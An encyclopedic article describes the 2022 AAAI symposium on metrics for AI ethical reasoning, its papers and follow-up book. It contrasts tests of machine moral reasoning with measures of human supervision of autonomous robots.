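# Ethical Computing: the 2022 AAAI Spring Symposium on Measuring AI's Ethical Reasoning

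## The symposium, its organisers and its published record

"Ethical Computing: Metrics for Measuring AI's Proficiency and Competency for Ethical Reasoning" was a research meeting held from 21 to 23 March 2022 as part of the spring symposium series of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its subject was machine ethics, the study of how to build and test machines that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. The symposium concentrated on ways to measure how well such machines make ethical decisions.

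AAAI spring symposia are smaller and slower-paced than conferences. The association runs several at the same time each year, generally in March on the American west coast. According to AAAI's *Call for Participation*, each symposium usually has 40 to 75 participants, and each participant attends only one. A symposium lasts two and a half days, which leaves more time for discussion than a one-day workshop does. The ethical computing organisers asked for papers of two to six pages, welcomed work in progress and reviewed the submissions themselves, so the papers are more likely to be proposals than finished studies.

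The 2022 series had nine symposia. Some had little to do with ethics, such as those on synthetic biology and on groups of robots with unreliable communications. Three others were closely related to Ethical Computing. They dealt with fairness and wellbeing, trust in human-machine teams, and how robots tell human teammates about their abilities. The series had also covered ethics before. *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium Series* (2025), a page from the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel's blog, mentions a 2016 symposium on moral considerations in non-human agents and a 2018 one on ethics, safety and trustworthiness. Judging by the titles, the emphasis on metrics was new in 2022.

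The ethical computing symposium was held online, although AAAI gives Stanford University as the site of the series, with remote attendance as an option. It was a "Virtual Meeting", according to its website, AAAI's *Approaches to Ethical Computing*, and its sessions ran over Zoom. The one exception was a plenary for all nine symposia on the second evening, which people could join at Stanford or from home.

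### The problem in the call for papers

The call for papers begins by describing a change in who makes ethical decisions. In the past, the people who made them mostly had a stake in the outcome and were close to the matter in time and place. When software approves a loan or steers a car, some of that responsibility moves to its designers, who may be far from where a dilemma arises and may never hear of it. They may also write a rule that seems right everywhere but has unforeseen effects in one town.

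Many researchers had responded to the opacity of modern AI by working on explainability, meaning methods that show people why a system produced a given output. The organisers thought this work was desirable but probably not enough to produce machines that can make ethical decisions. They did not explain why in their call, but a bank can explain exactly why its software refused a loan and the refusal can still be unfair.

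The organisers argued that ordinary software testing might not help either, because what counts as ethical often depends on judgements made within a particular situation. A tester normally writes down the correct output for a given input, then checks whether the program produces it. That works for a payroll system, but for an ethical decision the tester may be unable to write down the correct output in advance, since a small change in the circumstances can change the answer.

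The call conflates two difficulties, the variety of situations and disagreement about what is ethical. A tester can try only a limited number of situations, and more test cases would ease that problem, at least in principle. But the call also notes that people have studied what is ethical for centuries, and no number of test cases will settle a dispute over the right answer to each one. A metric that handles variety may therefore do nothing about disagreement.

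On the symposium's website, the organisers also compared AI to a child growing up and suggested that a system could improve its ethical reasoning by evaluating its own decisions. The shorter version of the text that AAAI circulated leaves out this suggestion. The organisers added that this would need new ways of evaluating the system's "proficiency and competency". Such evaluation is important because a system that judges its own decisions can get worse as easily as it can improve, and only an outside standard would show which had happened.

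The call does not define its central term, ethical reasoning competency, which roughly means how well a system makes and evaluates ethical decisions. The organisers treated the definition as part of the work. In their sample topics, they asked what a "sufficiently 'ethical' system" would be, how to turn principles into operations, and where the acceptable limits of a measure should lie. Another topic, "dangerous adaptations", concerned people instead of machines. It covered how to notice that technology is changing human behaviour for the worse before it is too late to act.

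They later gave a more practical reason for wanting such measures in the introduction to the book that followed the symposium. US contracting agencies, they wrote, had suggested that ethical AI might become a formal requirement with acceptance tests, the checks a buyer makes before taking delivery. A supplier would then need to know the pass mark, and the question about a "sufficiently" ethical system is in effect about where that mark lies.

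### Organisers and programme

The symposium's website lists seven organisers, five of them from Raytheon, the American defence and aerospace company. Two of the five worked at its research centre and three in its missiles and defence business. AAAI's call names Peggy Wu, Shannon Ellsworth, Michael Salpukas and Hsin-Fu Wu, who had spent 20 years in the US Navy, but omits the fifth, a research scientist. Of the other two organisers, Joseph Williams directed the Seattle office of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, according to PNNL's *Williams Elected 2021 Chair of IEEE Seattle Section* (2021). John Basl, the only philosopher in the group, is an associate professor who works on the ethics of emerging technologies, according to his Northeastern University staff profile, *John Basl*.

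This make-up had some effect on the programme's subjects. Raytheon organisers co-wrote two of the twelve talks. One of these, on robots that comply with military doctrine, had a companion talk on supervising unmanned systems, and one of the three guest speakers was to discuss military applications. Health care, education and transport appear in no title, although the call had listed them with military operations as sample domains. Still, most of the talks were not about defence, and it is unclear from the programme whether the organisers preferred defence papers or received more of them.

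AAAI scheduled six talks for the first day, four for the second and two for the last morning. The opening session included an ice-breaker in which participants were to share the most egregious marketing claim of "ethical AI" they had seen. Four of the Raytheon organisers later edited *Trolley Crash* (Wu, Salpukas and colleagues, 2024), which includes chapters matching ten of the twelve talks. The table lists the talks in order, and its last column gives any matching chapter.

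| Speakers on the programme | Subject | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Ari, Jahan, Mell, Wisniewski | Whether people judge a technology more leniently once they are used to it | 3 |
| Jenkins, Hammond, Loehr, Gilpin | Judging the human impact of machine learning one domain at a time | none |
| Olson | Joining what people do believe about morality to what they should believe | 5 |
| Sullins, Chella | Inner dialogue in robots as a step towards practical wisdom | 6 |
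| Licato | Why a machine that reasons about ethics must be able to interpret rules | 4 |
| Rzepka | Classifying acts as ethical or not, with and without generated consequences | 12 |
| Fleisher | What statistical fairness criteria can and cannot establish | none |
| Brutzman, Blais, H.-F. Wu, Markeloff, Andersen | A formal vocabulary for checking a robot's orders against doctrine and ethics | 7 |
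| Miller | Human control, and how long a robot can go without attention | 8 |
| Lupo, Vo, Locke | Continuous auditing of AI systems for ethical compliance | 9 |
| P. Wu, Israelsen, Srivastava, H.-F. Wu, Grabowski | A tiered scheme of evaluation metrics | 10 |
| Brutzman, Blais | Metrics for the ethical supervision of unmanned systems | 11 |

On the second afternoon, participants were to join the symposium on human-robot teaming for three invited talks. Bertram Malle of Brown University would speak on robots that explain and justify their actions and show awareness of norms. Yejin Choi, whose group had built Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts, would speak on the promises and perils of computational morality. Jason Stack of the US Office of Naval Research would give the military talk.

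At least two of the three talks took place. Malle and Stack both spoke in the joint session, according to the account of the human-robot teaming symposium in Adler, Crandall and colleagues' report on the series for AAAI's magazine. Stack described how the US Department of Defense tries to ensure that it uses AI ethically. Choi is not among the four invited speakers counted in the account, so it remains uncertain whether she gave her talk.

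### What the symposium left in print

The same magazine report has almost nothing on the ethical computing symposium itself. Under the symposium's title, Adler and colleagues reprint text from the call for papers and add that the organisers filed no formal report. The organisers of three of the other eight symposia filed none either. Time for discussion is the main reason to hold a symposium in this format, but there is no summary of what the participants said about the twelve proposals or of any agreement they reached.

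AAAI did not publish proceedings for the 2022 spring symposia. According to *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium Series*, it left publication to each symposium's organisers from 2019 until 2024, and some published nothing. Goodrich, Crandall and colleagues (2022) put the human-robot teaming papers online as an open collection, *Proceedings of the AAAI SSS-22 Symposium on "Closing the Assessment Loop"*, about two weeks after the meeting. The organisers of the fairness and wellbeing symposium published theirs that November.

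The ethical computing papers took longer to publish. Academic Press released the book, *Trolley Crash*, in January 2024, nearly two years after the talks. Its title plays on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The book has 248 pages and thirteen chapters. Ten chapters come from the talks, and the editors wrote an introduction, a chapter on terms and a closing chapter on open problems.

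The chapters are later versions of the talks, and some changed before publication. Rzepka announced a comparison of two ways of classifying acts, but his chapter, written with Kenji Araki, has a more modest title about "obtaining hints" to how language models make moral decisions. Lupo, Vo and Locke moved from a "risk-based" audit to an automated one. Brutzman and Blais replaced "unmanned systems" with "autonomous systems". Arianna Pipitone joined Sullins and Chella as an author, and Marcel Baltzer joined Miller. The book is therefore better evidence of what these researchers thought by 2024 than of what they told the audience in 2022.

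Two talks have no chapter in the book. Will Fleisher's, on statistical fairness criteria, is mentioned only in the introduction. The other, by Ryan Jenkins and his co-authors, is closely related to *Separating facts and evaluation* (2022), a journal article published five days before the symposium opened. In it, Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues set out a method for evaluating machine learning by the goals and values of the field that uses it, such as journalism or criminal justice. They developed the method with Underwriters Laboratories, a company known for product safety testing. Both talks dealt with the effects of ordinary machine learning on people, so the book focuses more on robots and moral reasoning than the programme did.

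### Two views of what to measure

The speakers disagreed, mostly without saying so, about what a metric for ethical AI should measure. Olson, Licato, Sullins and Chella, and Rzepka all start from the view that it should test the machine's own moral reasoning, though they have very different tests in mind. If the machine reasons well enough, people could in principle hand it decisions they now make themselves.

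The other view is that researchers should measure the people who supervise a machine and the people it affects, rather than the machine itself. Brutzman and Blais, Miller, and Lupo and his co-authors ask whether humans can direct a system, check it and answer for what it does. Ari and colleagues look at how familiarity with a technology changes people's judgement of it, and Jenkins and colleagues look at how machine learning affects the people in a given field. A machine with no moral reasoning could do well on such measures if its supervisors supervised it properly.

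The views are compatible, and a cautious buyer might want both sorts of test, but the approaches fail in different ways. A machine might answer moral questions very well and then act badly, in which case a test of its reasoning has measured the wrong thing. Supervision fails when the supervisor is out of contact, overloaded or too slow, which are the conditions in which people most want an autonomous machine.

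Wu and colleagues titled one part of *Trolley Crash* "Human Oversight vs. Ethical Simulation in Robots", which is close to this division. But the three chapters in that part, by Licato, Olson, and Sullins and his co-authors, are all about the machine's reasoning. The chapters on oversight are in the next part, among those on measuring and auditing, so the book never directly contrasts the two positions. The call for papers had leaned towards the machine's reasoning, referring to an AI's competency "in its own ethical reasoning". Six of the twelve talks addressed human oversight.

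## The case for testing the machine's own moral reasoning

A machine can answer a moral question correctly without reasoning well about it. It may have copied the answer from its data, or applied a rule without working out what the words in the rule mean. Olson, Licato, and Sullins and Chella all wanted tests that would expose this, though they disagreed about what good moral reasoning consists of.

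### Right answers by luck

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Within 15 hours it had both called feminism a "cult" and said that it loved feminism, and Microsoft took it down the same day. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) argues that a system that learns norms only from examples will hold whatever norms the examples contain. If its moral beliefs are true, that is only because the examples happened to be good, which philosophers call epistemic luck. His criticism covers Choi's Delphi model and a system he had built himself. Cleaning the training data does not solve the problem, because a system that keeps learning after its release will encounter more bad data.

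His remedy is to give the system some moral axioms, principles so basic that asking for a justification seems out of place. His main example is that harming others is wrong. The system must then solve what he calls the norm grounding problem. Given a norm whose only support is empirical, such as what people say or do, it must find a justification that connects the norm to an axiom or to another norm it has already grounded. A chatbot that could do this would reject a troll's claim that people should hate Jews, because the claim conflicts with an axiom. It could still record the claim as evidence of what some people think.

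Olson therefore distinguishes normative belief, a view of what ought to be done that rests only on empirical evidence, from normative knowledge, which is correctly grounded in first principles. Views about conventions can only be normative beliefs. The belief that one should wear a suit to a meeting, for example, rests only on what other people do and expect, so there is no deeper truth that a learner could reach by luck.

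Olson uses the moral-conventional task, a questionnaire from developmental psychology, to find out which state a machine is in. Psychologists describe a transgression, such as hitting someone or entering the wrong bathroom, and ask questions about it. Elliot Turiel and others argued that even young children treat moral and conventional wrongs differently. In their view, children think that hitting would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, but that permission can make a breach of convention acceptable.

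Olson's version for machines has these steps:

1. Train the system on a normal dataset of situations with correct moral labels.
2. Ask whether each transgression is permissible, and trace the system's justification for its answer.
3. Train the same system on an adversarial dataset, in which the labels are reversed. "You should not hit others with a bat" becomes "you should hit others with a bat", or at least "it is permissible". This dataset also contains false exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop.
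4. Ask about permissibility again, both in the original situations and in new contexts.

Psychologists ask a child to imagine that an authority has changed the rule, while Olson gives the machine data in which the rule has changed. He adds "uncertain" as a possible answer so that a system doesn't have to guess about unfamiliar situations. He leaves out the usual question about how serious each wrong is because it does not measure luck. Each of the other four questions, which psychologists call probes, has its own metric.

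| Probe | Question | Metric for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Permissibility | Is it OK to do this? | Percentage of answers that match the normal labels |
| Justification | Why is it bad? | Precision and recall in tracing moral wrongs, but not conventional ones, to axioms |
| Authority contingency | Would it be OK if an authority said so? | After the reversed data, percentage of moral wrongs the system still condemns, and percentage of conventional wrongs it now permits |
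| Generality | Is it OK in another place or time? | The same two percentages in other contexts, with conventions changing only where the new data support it |

Precision here is the share of the system's links to axioms that are correct. Recall is the share of the links it should have made that it made. A person has to check the justifications.

To see how the authority probe works, suppose a test contains 50 moral wrongs and 40 conventional ones, and three systems condemn all 90 after the normal training. An ordinary test would give each system 100%, but the probe then uses the reversed data to tell them apart.

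| System (invented) | Moral wrongs still condemned | Conventional wrongs now permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 50 (20%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| B | 48 of 50 (96%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| C | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

System A copies its data, so its perfect score in the first round was mostly luck. B shows the pattern Olson wants. C keeps every moral verdict but cannot learn a new convention, so it would still condemn people for eating with their fingers in a country where that is normal. A tester who looked only at the moral wrongs would rank C first, and one who looked only at the conventions would choose A. Adding the columns together does not help much either, because A would get 48 out of 90 and C 50, nearly the same total for opposite faults.

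Olson argues that a model needs axioms because later data could override what it learned from carefully chosen ethical data. A developer might think it simpler to train the model on such data and then let it learn from the world, but it would be easy to expose the model to millions of corrupting examples, a process that might take lifetimes with a person.

Olson also raises a harder objection to his own proposal. The axioms come from the designers, so a system that relies on them still relies on testimony and merely gives the designers' more weight than that of people it meets later. Olson replies that the axioms should be extremely abstract, so that they depend less on one society's outlook. He still takes the objection seriously and calls for work on a more autonomous ethical framework.

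The reply only partly succeeds. Abstract principles do attract wider agreement, but whether a system has good axioms still depends on luck in who designed it. If the same people write the axioms and the answer key, a high score shows that the system still follows their principles, whether or not those principles are right. The objection doesn't defeat the more practical claim that a system which passes the test is harder to corrupt after its release. Tay's users showed why this resistance is worth measuring.

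### Training in an inverted world

Olson later ran a version of the test with his doctoral adviser, Forbus. Their program, described in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023), stores norms as logical statements. When it receives evidence about a norm, it calculates lower and upper limits on the evidence's support for each verdict, and it adopts a verdict as a belief when the midpoint reaches 0.9. One version had no axioms, and the other had five. Four forbade harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and the fifth required helping others.

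The program derives specific judgements from these axioms. When asked about kicking a dog, it searches a large store of general knowledge, which classifies a dog as a kind of agent and kicking an agent as a kind of harm. Harming an agent is forbidden, so kicking a dog is too. These derived judgements always take priority over beliefs learned from evidence, however often someone tells the program that kicking dogs is good.

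Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of transgressions from earlier psychological studies and reversed their labels to make an "Inverted World", where hitting people and talking back to a teacher are obligatory. After removing duplicates, they tested both versions on 34 moral and 75 conventional cases.

| Version | Moral cases judged correctly | Conventions of the Inverted World learned |
|---|---|---|
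| Without axioms | 0 of 34 (0%) | 75 of 75 (100%) |
| With axioms | 28 of 34 (82%) | 74 of 75 (99%) |

The version without axioms is an extreme case of system A, and the version with axioms is fairly close to B. In a separate run, Olson and Forbus trained the program on the normal data. Both versions answered every permissibility question correctly, so the ordinary test could not distinguish them. Olson and Forbus did not run the generality probe.

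The program's six moral failures all concerned the obligation to help. It got only one of the seven cases under that obligation right, but all 27 that fell under a prohibition. This is because a ban on all harm logically forbids every particular kind of harm, but an obligation to help does not require any particular kind of help, since one could help in some other way. The program therefore had no grounds to reject the claim that one should not help an injured person. An assistant or care robot with this gap could still learn to neglect people, though not to be cruel to them.

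The result for prohibitions is less impressive than it looks, because the program's design guarantees that reversed data cannot overturn a judgement it has derived from an axiom. The experiment tested only whether the program could find the right derivation, and the researchers helped it considerably by adding any concept that an axiom needed and its store of knowledge lacked. The experiment is good evidence that protecting moral judgements need not stop a system from learning conventions. It provides little evidence about whether the method would work in a language model, which has no separate store of axioms that training leaves untouched.

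The distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, on which the test rests, is also open to doubt. The studies from which Olson and Forbus took their cases sometimes differed on whether an act was a moral or a conventional wrong, and Olson and Forbus settled these differences by following their own axioms. Some cultures draw the line elsewhere. The cultural psychologist Richard Shweder has described a Brahman belief that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. For a believer this is a matter of harm, just as hitting is. Olson and Forbus say that the belief is mistaken and that the rule could at most be a convention. They may be right, but this is a moral position they have built into the answer key, and someone who rejects it will not accept the score.

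### Arguing about what a rule means

The program with axioms learned every convention except that one should talk back to one's teacher, because it had found a link between talking back and harm in its stored knowledge. Whether rudeness is a form of harm depends on what "harm" means, which an axiom against harm does not define. Olson acknowledged this gap in his symposium paper, and John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, made it his main subject.

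Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, argues that nearly all rules in human language contain open-textured terms, words such as "harm" or "vehicle" whose application to new cases the rule does not settle. He adapts an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A homeowners' association buys a guard robot and gives it one rule, "No vehicles in the park". The robot confiscates a child's toy car. The owners limit the rule to motorised vehicles, and the robot then counts a wheelchair as a violation. After another revision and a software update, it blocks an ambulance. Each revision adds words that also need interpreting, and the final rule allows "reasonable exceptions", a term vaguer than "vehicle".

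More training data would not fully solve this. At one stage in the story, the robot uses a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, and a group of people arrives on small mopeds. The network's confidence that a moped is a vehicle is 50.01% for some and 49.99% for others, so the robot sends half the group away. An engineer could explain how the network produced these figures, but nobody could justify treating the riders differently. Licato distinguishes explaining an output from arguing for it, which means giving people a reason to accept it.

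His own standard is that a machine should follow the interpretation best supported by "minimally defeasible" interpretive arguments. An interpretive argument is a reason for or against reading an expression a particular way. It might appeal to the ordinary meaning of a word, to precedent or to the purpose of the rule. An argument is defeasible if a counterargument could defeat it, and minimally defeasible if the attacks it is open to are as few and as weak as possible.

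Suppose the park's rule now bans motorised devices louder than 75 decibels, with reasonable exceptions for ethical or emergency reasons. A charity arrives for its annual picnic on scooters that produce 75.1 decibels. Licato lists arguments on both sides. The arguments for letting them in are that charity is an ethical reason and that police do not usually stop a driver for doing 75.1 miles an hour where the limit is 75. The arguments against are that 75.1 is more than 75 and that the people who wrote the rule wanted exceptions to be rare and urgent.

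He does not play out the debate, but it might go as follows. The robot first proposes to admit the scooters because the picnic is for charity. An opponent points out that any noisy event could then get in by raising money. The robot then argues more narrowly that the picnic takes place once a year and nobody could hear the extra tenth of a decibel. The opponent can still insist that the limit allows no exceptions, but can no longer say that admitting the scooters defeats the purpose of the rule. The new argument is harder to attack, and it gives the robot some guidance for the next day, when a different charity turns up with much louder scooters.

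Consistency of this kind is the best part of Licato's case. He imagines an oracle that always produces the best interpretation but gives no reasons, and maintains that a system that argues for its interpretations would still be preferable. He doubts that an oracle could find the best interpretation without weighing arguments internally, though this is speculation. But he also observes that people treated differently under the same rule are entitled to know why, and this holds however accurate the oracle is.

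Critics might prefer a robot that shuts down when it is unsure. Licato accepts this as a short-term measure, but a robot that cannot interpret rules may not detect that it has misunderstood one. The robot that took the toy car was not unsure, so it would not have shut down. Doing nothing is also a decision, and sometimes a bad one, as when someone in the park needs help.

The standard has weaknesses as a measure of ethical reasoning. Licato concedes that it cannot serve as a general definition of a strong argument, because it depends on knowing which attacks are strong. He offers it as a guide for a machine's search and doubts that any argument will ever be beyond attack. When two interpretations rest on different values and are equally hard to attack, he would let the machine choose the one more acceptable to its main stakeholders, who may be its owners. That is reasonable for running a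 park, but in a serious moral dispute the owner's preference could decide the cases in which people most want an independent judgement. The method also takes the rules as given, so a machine that interprets an unjust rule correctly will act unjustly.

Licato wrote in 2021 that AI could not consistently generate lists of arguments like the one about the scooters. Language models now do this easily, and judging the arguments is now the harder part. A model that can write a good defence of either interpretation has not shown that it would choose the right one. To get a score from the standard, a tester would need agreed cases. Licato, Marji and Abraham (2019) had already collected a dataset of ethical rules, scenarios and interpretations, and Licato's chapter in the book edited by Wu and colleagues has a section on benchmark tasks for systems that interpret rules.

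### A robot that thinks aloud

John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, and Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, start from a different idea of moral competence. Aristotle used phronesis, or practical wisdom, to mean the skill of judging what is right in a particular situation, and artificial phronesis would be its counterpart in a machine. According to the 2023 paper *Artificial consciousness*, a wise agent does not follow one ethical theory, and nobody can reduce its skill to rules. It has to understand who is involved and what is at stake, improvise when a situation is new, and revise its behaviour afterwards. On this view, neither Olson's axioms nor Licato's arguments about rules would be enough, although a wise machine might use both.

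A skill that nobody can write down is hard to test, so Sullins and Chella suggest listening to the machine talk to itself. In *Competent Ethical Reasoning in Robots*, Sullins (2023) starts from the idea in psychology that inner speech, the silent conversation people have with themselves, helps them notice what matters in a problem. He adds that it plays a part in skilled moral reasoning. Chella's laboratory had built a robot that has this kind of conversation aloud. In an example from *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, a man named Bill asks the robot to put a knife on the wrong side of a plate. The robot says to itself that Bill may not know the rule or may be testing it, then asks him whether he really wants to break etiquette. If he does, the robot tells itself that it does not want to disappoint him and puts the knife where he asked.

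Talking seems to help the robot Pepper finish its tasks. *What robots want?*, a 2021 study of Pepper, distinguishes evaluative inner speech, about the risks and benefits of a decision, from moral inner speech, about whether the decision is right. According to *We can now hear an AI robot's thought process*, Freethink's news report on the study, Pepper completed 26 of 30 dilemmas (87%) when it could talk through them and 18 (60%) when it could not. A typical dilemma was a command that broke an established rule. Pepper completed a dilemma if it finished the task before running out of possible actions, so the higher rate does not show that it acted more ethically. Its human partner could also hear the problem and respond, which may explain some of the improvement.

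The robot's speech may reveal little about its reasoning. In the knife example, the robot retrieves its sentences from memory, and Freethink notes that researchers had trained Pepper to be able to say everything it said. Such a robot can voice a moral concern because someone wrote the concern down for it. Olson's test has an advantage over relying on the robot's word because it changes the evidence and checks whether the verdict changes too.

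In *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications*, Chella, Pipitone and Sullins (2024) describe preliminary tests that grew out of the symposium talk. People and machines face an ethical problem together, and the experiment does not try to separate the robot's reasoning from its partner's. They hypothesize that a team will reach more ethical outcomes if the machine can share its reasoning. They also expect people to trust such a machine more, and to have good grounds for doing so.

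Pipitone, Seidita, Sullins and Chella took a larger step with a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. A post about the study, *The Thinking Robot inspires practical wisdom in Humans*, describes a virtual game in which each participant and a robot set the table for an important lunch at a nursing home. The participant prepared the place of a resident with Alzheimer's disease, and the robot prepared the place of a diner without special needs. One group worked with a robot that thought aloud, and a control group worked with a robot that did not. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who had heard the robot think showed more awareness of the right choices for the resident and more empathy, even if they had no experience of caring for people.

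The post gives no figures for the size of this effect, and the study's design does not show that inner speech caused it. The control group may have heard less about the residents' needs, and a printed reminder might have worked as well. More importantly for the symposium's question, the study measured practical wisdom in the people who listened to the robot. A robot with no wisdom of its own could produce the same result by reciting the right sentences at the right time.

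In *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design*, Pipitone, Chella and De Caro (2026) propose a robot architecture that combines inner speech with the Aretai model, which divides practical wisdom into capacities such as moral perception, deliberation, emotional regulation and motivation. The robot would use inner speech to put into words what matters morally in a situation, weigh its options and keep its actions in line with its judgement. It would then learn from the outcome, which a robot reciting stored sentences cannot do.

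## The case for measuring human supervision and effects on people

The captain of a warship answers for what the crew does. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) want this to stay true when some of the crew are robots. They hold that only humans can take on moral responsibility, so investigators must be able to trace any failure to a particular person, such as a programmer or a commander. That person must also have been able to foresee the outcome, so the robot must be predictable. On this view, a commander needs to know whether a robot will keep to its orders and has little use for its score on moral questions.

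The group works mainly at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, where research on underwater robots began in the early 1990s. Its aim, according to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, is to give commanders confidence that distant machines "will do what they are told to do" and nothing they are told not to do. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) argued in an earlier position paper, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, that a single, legally culpable person could then be responsible for defining the whole mission correctly.

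Others still hold this view. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing danger is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. Competition with China makes this more likely, because officers come to see hesitation as a weakness. If Filler is right, a test of supervision should put the supervisor under time pressure.

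### Orders that software can check

The group's first vehicle, Phoenix, carried a separate computer that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning in formal logic. It worked at sea, but the researchers realised that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite state machine, a flow chart with fixed steps and fixed rules for moving between them, so they could check every possible outcome. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints, which the group began to add in the 2010s.

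In the current scheme, a mission is a chart of goals, and the robot leaves each goal when it succeeds, fails permanently, or recognises that continuing would break a constraint. If an engine does not start at the first attempt, the goal is still under way and has not yet failed. Constraints have a separate branch from failures because they often require a different next step. For example, a drone with a dead motor needs collecting, while one that finds a helicopter in its path may only need to wait.

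*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a technical report funded by Raytheon, applies the scheme to a search for a sailor overboard. A robot aircraft or boat helps the crew, who follow their usual emergency procedure and can take manual control of the robot or order it to stand off. The mission has four phases. The branches in this table are a simplified illustration.

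| Phase | If it succeeds | If it fails | If a constraint applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Go to the search area | Report the fault so that the crew can send another vehicle | Wait for instructions |
| Rendezvous with the sailor | Start tracking | Report and return | Stand off until the rescue helicopter has passed |
| Track the sailor until safe | Return to the ship | Alert the ship and give the last known position | Back away and keep watching from a distance |
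| Return and recovery | End the mission | Signal for collection | Wait clear of the ship |

Four phases with three outcomes each give at most 3⁴, or 81, combinations, and software can go through them all. A loop such as "search again" could make the number of combinations infinite, so the researchers allow loops only with a time limit.

A planner writes the mission in a structured command language that sailors can read and software can convert into programs for different robots. Other software translates it into the mission execution ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, with rules about how they relate. The ontology records which goals a vehicle can execute and which constraints it can tell are about to be breached. If the orders require the drone to keep clear of other rescue craft, but the ontology does not list it as able to detect them, the mission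 should fail the check. The planner can then choose another drone or change the orders so that a crew member keeps watch.

A pass is meant to establish that the vehicles can carry out their goals and that no way of executing the mission breaks a constraint. The software can also verify that at least some executions might achieve the goals, which is useful because a drone that never leaves the deck breaks no constraints.

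The proof is only as reliable as the information people enter. If someone has entered that the drone can detect other craft, the check takes this as true. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge in the symposium paper that they assume a robot understands its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. A drone that mistakes a helicopter for a gull could therefore pass the check. They also assume that the mission plan has already settled any competing ethical priorities. Backing away from a rescue boat might mean losing sight of the sailor, and the orders will still be consistent if the commander ranks these two concerns badly.

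The ontology also has a technical weakness because it uses OWL, a standard web language whose logic treats a missing fact as unknown instead of false. If a rule requires every goal to have a constraint branch and the planner forgets one, the software may infer that an unnamed branch exists. It may also treat two differently named things as the same. These inferences make sense when combining data from the web, but they don't help find gaps in an order. The researchers were exploring another standard, SHACL, to avoid them.

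The hardest scenario in the 2020 report shows the problem of perception. An enemy makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. In the first version, a robot that simply senses, decides and acts attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the second, the robot must first identify the contact and get human authorisation, and the attack does not happen. This protection depends on the person recognising a decoy that has fooled the sensors. Brutzman and colleagues wrote both versions to illustrate their design, so the scenario is not evidence of how often a real officer would recognise the decoy.

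Supporters of machine reasoning would object that no planner can foresee every case. The constraint branch answers this fairly well, because a planner can order the robot to stop and ask without anticipating what will go wrong. In the 2017 version, the robot can even take this branch when it cannot tell whether it has succeeded. But it must still notice that something is wrong, and a word like "interfere" in the drone's orders is as open to interpretation as Licato's "vehicle".

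Brutzman and Blais's second talk was about metrics for "demonstrating ethical supervision", in the words of AAAI's programme. It therefore turned from the orders to the people giving them. The 2020 report suggests what such metrics might build on, because it proposes qualifying robots for missions much as the navy qualifies sailors, with four levels:

1. Lifesaving close to the commander, as with the sailor overboard.
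2. Lifesaving at a long distance, such as tracking a lifeboat over the horizon.
3. Lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with an emphasis on restraint.
4. The same in places where an enemy is trying to deceive the robot, with human authorisation for lethal force.

Testers would run the robot through simulated scenarios and study the mission logs. The levels order missions sensibly by difficulty but set no pass mark, so a buyer would have to decide how many scenarios a robot must complete and how many mistakes it may make.

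### How long a machine can go unsupervised

At the third level the robot may lose contact with its commander, so it matters how long it can safely operate alone. Researchers in human-robot interaction measure a related quantity called neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can go without human attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. To measure it, a tester has someone instruct the robot and then switch to another task, and records how the robot's performance changes over time.

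The measure helps determine how many robots one person can manage. If each robot can go N minutes without attention and then needs I minutes of it, the number is roughly N/I + 1. If N is twelve and I is three, one person could manage five robots. The number depends on the surroundings, since a drone that can go twelve minutes without attention over open sea may go only two in a crowded harbour.

Christopher Miller's talk extended the idea to ethics. He called it "initial thoughts" on how to define, model and measure ethical neglect tolerance and meaningful human control, and the title of his later chapter with Marcel Baltzer also uses that phrase. By analogy with the ordinary measure, ethical neglect tolerance would be how long a machine can go without attention before its behavior falls below an acceptable ethical standard.

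The analogy turns a vague demand for oversight into a number of minutes, but it is imperfect. Ordinary performance often declines gradually, as when a drone drifts off its search pattern and covers less of the sea. An ethical failure can come without warning, as when the drone flies into the path of a helicopter. Average time to failure is a poor guide to such cases, and a limit on risk might work better. If the chance of a serious breach is 0.1% in each unsupervised minute, the total risk reaches about 1% after ten minutes and nearly 6% after an hour, so a commander who accepts a 1% risk must check every ten minutes. Someone still has to define a serious breach, and testers need a great many trials to estimate a risk that small.

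Meaningful human control requires that people understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does. A time limit does not ensure this, because a supervisor could look at a screen every ten minutes without understanding the system. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) propose three measurable components of such control for teams of people and AI, including a subjective one. A supervisor's own impression is worth recording, but it should not be the only measure, because people can feel in control of a system they misunderstand.

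The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a design in which the machine handles the non-moral tasks and a person takes over when they notice that a situation calls for a moral decision. The person can deal with cases the designers didn't foresee, but someone busy with four other robots may not notice them. A useful measure of ethical neglect tolerance would therefore include the time a supervisor needs to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do.

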